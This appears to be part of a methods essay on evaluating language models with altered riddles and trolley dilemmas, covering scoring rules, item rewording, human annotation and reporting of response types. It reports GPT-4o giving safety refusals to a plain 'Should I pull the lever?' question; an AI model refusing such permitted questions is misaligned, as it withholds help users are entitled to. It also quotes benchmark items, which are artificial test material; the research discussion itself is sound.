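The replies showed two kinds of exception. A plain answer can work for an original riddle, as in the one about three girls who share an umbrella and stay dry because the umbrella is big. The original answer can also still work for an altered riddle. In the team's test, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and leaves the next day, but he could still have a horse called Sunday, as in the original.

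The team therefore based its main results on a permissive rule, which also accepts listed alternatives that make logical sense. Under this rule, people's scores rose from 36.7% to 50.5% on the original riddles and from 77.4% to 80.5% on the altered ones.

The team relaxed its scoring rule after seeing the data. Such changes can easily favor researchers' own theories, but this one weakened the evidence for the team's theory. The models' odds of being right were about 14 times as high on the original riddles as on the altered ones under the strict rule, and about 11 times as high under the permissive rule. The team published both sets of results, so readers can check that the main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of rule.

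Permissive scoring accepts an unexpected answer only if it solves the riddle as written, so silently substituting the familiar riddle doesn't earn credit by itself. "It isn't raining" can't explain how three girls stayed dry on a rainy walk, so it is wrong under both rules, even if the writer probably made a slip. The horse called Sunday gets credit because that answer happens to fit the new text too, though a model could have recalled it without reading that text.

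Both rules also give no credit to a reply with more than one answer. The prompt asked for "one definitive answer", so a model had to disobey it to answer both versions. The team then excluded replies whose reasoning it couldn't classify, including those with several answers. Together with empty replies, these came to only 87 out of 5,400, so excluding them barely affects the results. Exclusions would matter more in the invented sample, where dropping the 15 replies that answer both versions leaves 40 literal answers out of 85, or 47%.

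Permissive scoring is also fair only if graders apply it to every model. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues, included a category for unexpected but correct answers. The researchers had reviewed the wrong answers of only some models and realised that this was unfair to the others. They couldn't review all 18,866 different wrong answers, so they also checked every unreviewed answer that appeared at least six times. For altered dilemmas, a cutoff like this would catch the familiar answer, which many models give, but could miss an unusual reading that only one model gave.

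### Rewording the question

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues mostly changed the questions rather than the scoring. When a model gave a valid answer they hadn't intended, they reworded the altered puzzle to rule that answer out. They also rewrote 43 open-ended questions to narrow the possible answers. In one, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. They changed the question from how the dog did it to whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

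The intended answer is that the dog is bald. Giving two options makes the answer much easier to mark, but it also shows the model what kind of explanation to consider. A similar rewrite of the trolley problem might ask whether pulling the lever would save five lives or none. Models would probably do better, but the score would no longer measure how often they notice without help that the people are already dead.

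Graders compared replies with the intended answer, ignored whether another explanation was plausible, and marked a reply wrong if they were unsure. This is why the flagged repair in the ants puzzle got no credit.

Rewording also didn't remove every ambiguous item. In the altered puzzle about the condemned man, the first room is "full of fireplace of raging fires". This room is meant to be the safest because the fire is in a fireplace. Choosing the hungry lions is still a mistake, but the phrase is garbled enough that a reader could reasonably think the first room is deadly too.

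*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* describes a lighter fix for the puzzles in ReasoningTrap. Where a change had created several plausible answers, the researchers added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution". This helps a model choose between solutions under one reading of a puzzle, but not between two readings. If the farmer's boat has no stated limit, a literal reader and one who assumes the writer forgot the limit can both follow the instruction and still solve different puzzles. The instruction is also a hint that the puzzle is easier than it looks.

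The researchers filtered the mathematics problems in ReasoningTrap much more heavily, keeping 34 of 450 altered AIME problems and 50 of 650 from MATH500. They required each problem to be mathematically valid, to have a solution, and to be solved differently from the original. A problem can meet all three requirements and still look like it contains a typo, so the filtering doesn't rule out that models answered the original problem because they took the change for a mistake.

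### Items with no settled answer

In *Misguided Attention*, cpldcpu kept at least one item while acknowledging that it was unclear. In the original paradox of the unexpected hanging, a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a weekday of the following week and that the day will be a surprise. In the altered version, the prisoner doesn't know the day until the executioner tells him on Monday, and he is hanged on Friday. The question is whether the execution was a surprise. The news on Monday may well have been a surprise, but by Friday the prisoner had known for days, so a grader would have trouble marking either yes or no wrong. cpldcpu found every model's answer confusing.

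cpldcpu's treatment of some altered riddles suggests a way to score without agreeing on the right answer. One reads "I'm tall when I'm young, and I'm taller when I'm old", and cpldcpu's only comment is that the answer is definitely not a candle, which is the answer to the usual riddle. People may disagree about whether the answer is a tree or a giraffe, but they can all recognise the familiar answer. Researchers could count familiar answers to altered dilemmas in the same way and leave the question of whether to excuse them until later.

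### A trolley problem that the prompt doesn't describe

Unclear scenarios have already caused problems in research on moral judgment. In a 2025 study, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more likely to favor sacrificing one person to save five than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Their prompt didn't describe the trolley problem. It began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die.

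*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. The table shows how GPT-4o, now an old model, answered four wordings over 100 runs each.

| Wording | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named only, "Should I pull the lever?" | 14 | 17 | 48 | 21 |
| Named only, "Should you pull the lever?" | 38 | 59 | 3 | 0 |
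| Named only, "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully described, "Should I pull the lever?" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Describing the dilemma raised GPT-4o's support for pulling the lever from 14% to 100%. In some of the larger set of replies to the original prompt, a model asked which scenario the user had in mind. A listener who isn't sure what a speaker means might well ask this, but a test that accepts only yes or no can't credit it.

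Uncertainty about the scenario can't be the whole explanation, because asking whether pulling the lever was permissible raised the figure to 99% without any description. Himmelreich attributes the low original figure to safety refusals, which GPT-4o tends to give when a user asks for advice with "Should I". But the version with the description also asks "Should I", and GPT-4o answered yes every time. Adding the description or asking about permissibility seems to be enough on its own to raise the figure.

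Results also depend on how a researcher treats unclear replies. In 1,000 replies to the original prompt, GPT-4o said yes 303 times and no 207 times, so it favored pulling the lever in 30% of all replies but in 59% of those with a clear answer. Its refusal rate was 43.6% if replies that apologized and then discussed the dilemma counted as refusals, and 13.7% if they didn't. Himmelreich argues that researchers should analyse such replies instead of excluding them, and the same applies to altered dilemmas. A model that asks whether the five people are really dead has done better than one that answers as if they were alive without saying so.

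In the study, GPT-4o-mini answered yes in all 100 replies to the original question, but it still answered yes in 91 when asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever. Its answers evidently reflected a bias toward "yes" more than any position on the lever. A test should therefore include some altered dilemmas phrased so that the literal answer is yes and some phrased so that it is no.

GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the original prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the prompt and model version stayed the same. Researchers comparing two wordings should therefore collect both sets of replies at the same time.

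*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports a similar problem in choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Changing the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the preferences of Llama 2, a small and now very old model. If changing the labels can reverse a model's preference, a single wording of the dead-people prompt can't show how a model reads it.

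### Keeping only the items that people agree on

Researchers could ask people to say in their own words what each altered dilemma means, and keep only the dilemmas that nearly everyone interprets the same way. Annotators for *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, did something similar with ordinary questions, checking that each had only one valid interpretation and making small edits to those that didn't.

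Asking people how they read the dilemma would answer the complaint that the answer key represents only the test designer's reading. If 48 out of 50 people say the trolley is heading for corpses, someone defending the model's answer can hardly claim that a sensible reader would assume the people on the track were alive.

Researchers need to ask more than a few people how they read each item. Suppose 80% of readers take an item literally, and researchers keep only items on which at least 90% of the people they ask agree. If they ask ten people, this item would get through by chance more than a third of the time. If they ask 50, it would get through about 5% of the time.

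Keeping only the items that people read the same way also tends to remove those where the change could easily be a slip, such as the missing limit on the farmer's boat. The charitable-reading defense is strongest for these items. Without them, a test can show whether models misread clear text, but not whether they distinguish likely slips from unlikely ones. It would be better to keep all the items and record how many people took each one literally.

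Even when people agree on a reading, they may have misread the text. Many people overlook the word "survivors" when a question asks where to bury them, and they could also overlook "dead" in a dilemma about five dead people. Researchers would need to ask anyone who describes five living people whether they noticed the word.

Models can't replace the people, because the models may share the habit being tested. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) used three models to flag questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. All three flagged the same 5.3% of the questions, and about 42% were flagged by at least one. The researchers used models partly because most people lack the specialist knowledge to judge such questions. That is reasonable for a technical exam, but anyone can say whether they think the people on a trolley track are alive. For the blood-transfusion case, researchers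 could ask doctors.

A majority of models can also be right when the answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a school mathematics problem with an ambiguous phrase about "twice the cost". The key follows one reading, but 107 of 134 models, including all the strongest reasoning models, chose another that the auditors consider more natural. With altered dilemmas, the majority may just be repeating the familiar answer, so we can't use a vote among models to distinguish a better reading from a shared mistake.

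### Telling the model that the wording is deliberate

If the prompt says that its wording is deliberate, a model that recommends pulling the lever can't be excused for assuming the user made a slip. But nobody adds such an assurance to an ordinary trolley problem, so it also gives the model a good reason to look for something odd. The score then shows whether the model can take the change into account after a warning, but not how often it would do so without one, or whether it was reading charitably when it earlier answered the familiar version.

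Researchers can reduce this problem by adding the no-typo assurance to unaltered dilemmas too, so that it doesn't always signal a change. They also need to test a sentence that only asks for careful reading, which ReasoningTrap's no-typo test did not include. Suppose silent substitutions fall from 35 in 100 to 30 with the request for care, and to 5 with the assurance. About 25 would then seem to depend on the possibility of a mistake, which would be good evidence for the charitable-reading defense. If both sentences brought the number down to 5, careless reading would be the better explanation.

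### Asking the model to restate the scenario

Researchers can wait until the model has answered before asking questions that might reveal how the dilemma was altered. They could then ask it to repeat the text's description of the people on each track, and after that to infer what the writer meant.

The model's advice to pull the lever is consistent with charitable reading only if it interprets the writer as meaning living people. If it reports that the text itself describes five living people, it has misreported the prompt, which is hard to excuse even if it was sensible to assume the writer meant living people.

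The follow-up questions can't change the recorded answer, but they do prompt the model to reread the text. If it missed the word "dead" the first time, it may notice it now and claim to have assumed a typo. This check is therefore better at ruling out a charitable reading than at confirming one.

### Making a slip costly or unlikely

A charitable reader should use a dilemma's setting to judge how likely a slip in the wording is and how much harm a wrong guess could do. If the words "five dead people" come from an accident report that two officials have checked and signed, a slip is unlikely, and the reader should give the literal answer. If a doctor is asking about a patient in a hurried message, a slip may be quite likely, but a wrong guess could do serious harm, so the reader should mention the discrepancy or ask about it.

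A new setting also makes the text less like the familiar version, which was the problem with Malek and colleagues' retold puzzles. Researchers could instead change only a sentence before the dilemma, so that the dilemma itself resembles the famous text equally in both versions. In one version, the user would say that they were typing the problem from memory, and in the other that they had copied it from a checked document. A charitable reader should substitute the familiar dilemma less often in the second version.

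Raising the stakes may also lead to refusals, which don't show how a model read the question. Models that refuse to give advice about a trolley may refuse to give it about a patient too. For a first experiment, it would be safer to vary how likely a slip is and keep the stakes the same.

### Reporting the four kinds of response separately

The simplest improvement is to publish the four counts, such as 40, 15, 10 and 35, instead of a single score. Readers who accept only literal answers can use the first count, and those who value openness can add the next two, without either group having to accept the researchers' view of what the writer meant. The counts would also show whether a new model has stopped giving the familiar answer or has only started to mention that it is giving it.

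The counts have to come from prompts that allow all four kinds of reply. If a prompt requires a yes or no, or one definitive answer, some replies that might have mentioned the discrepancy are counted as literal or silent instead.

Sorting replies by kind is also harder than marking them right or wrong. When a person checked 240 of the automated judgments for *The Riddle Riddle*, agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 to 0.93 for whether an answer was correct and 0.81 to 0.83 for the type of reasoning. Flagged repairs could be even harder to sort, because a reply may mention the dead people in passing without saying which version it is answering. Two people should sort a sample independently, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

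With 35 silent substitutions in 100 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and it covers only that one wording of the dilemma. Four groups may not be enough, because refusals need a separate count, and so do questions such as "Do you mean that the five people are already dead?", which answer neither version but show the user what is unclear.
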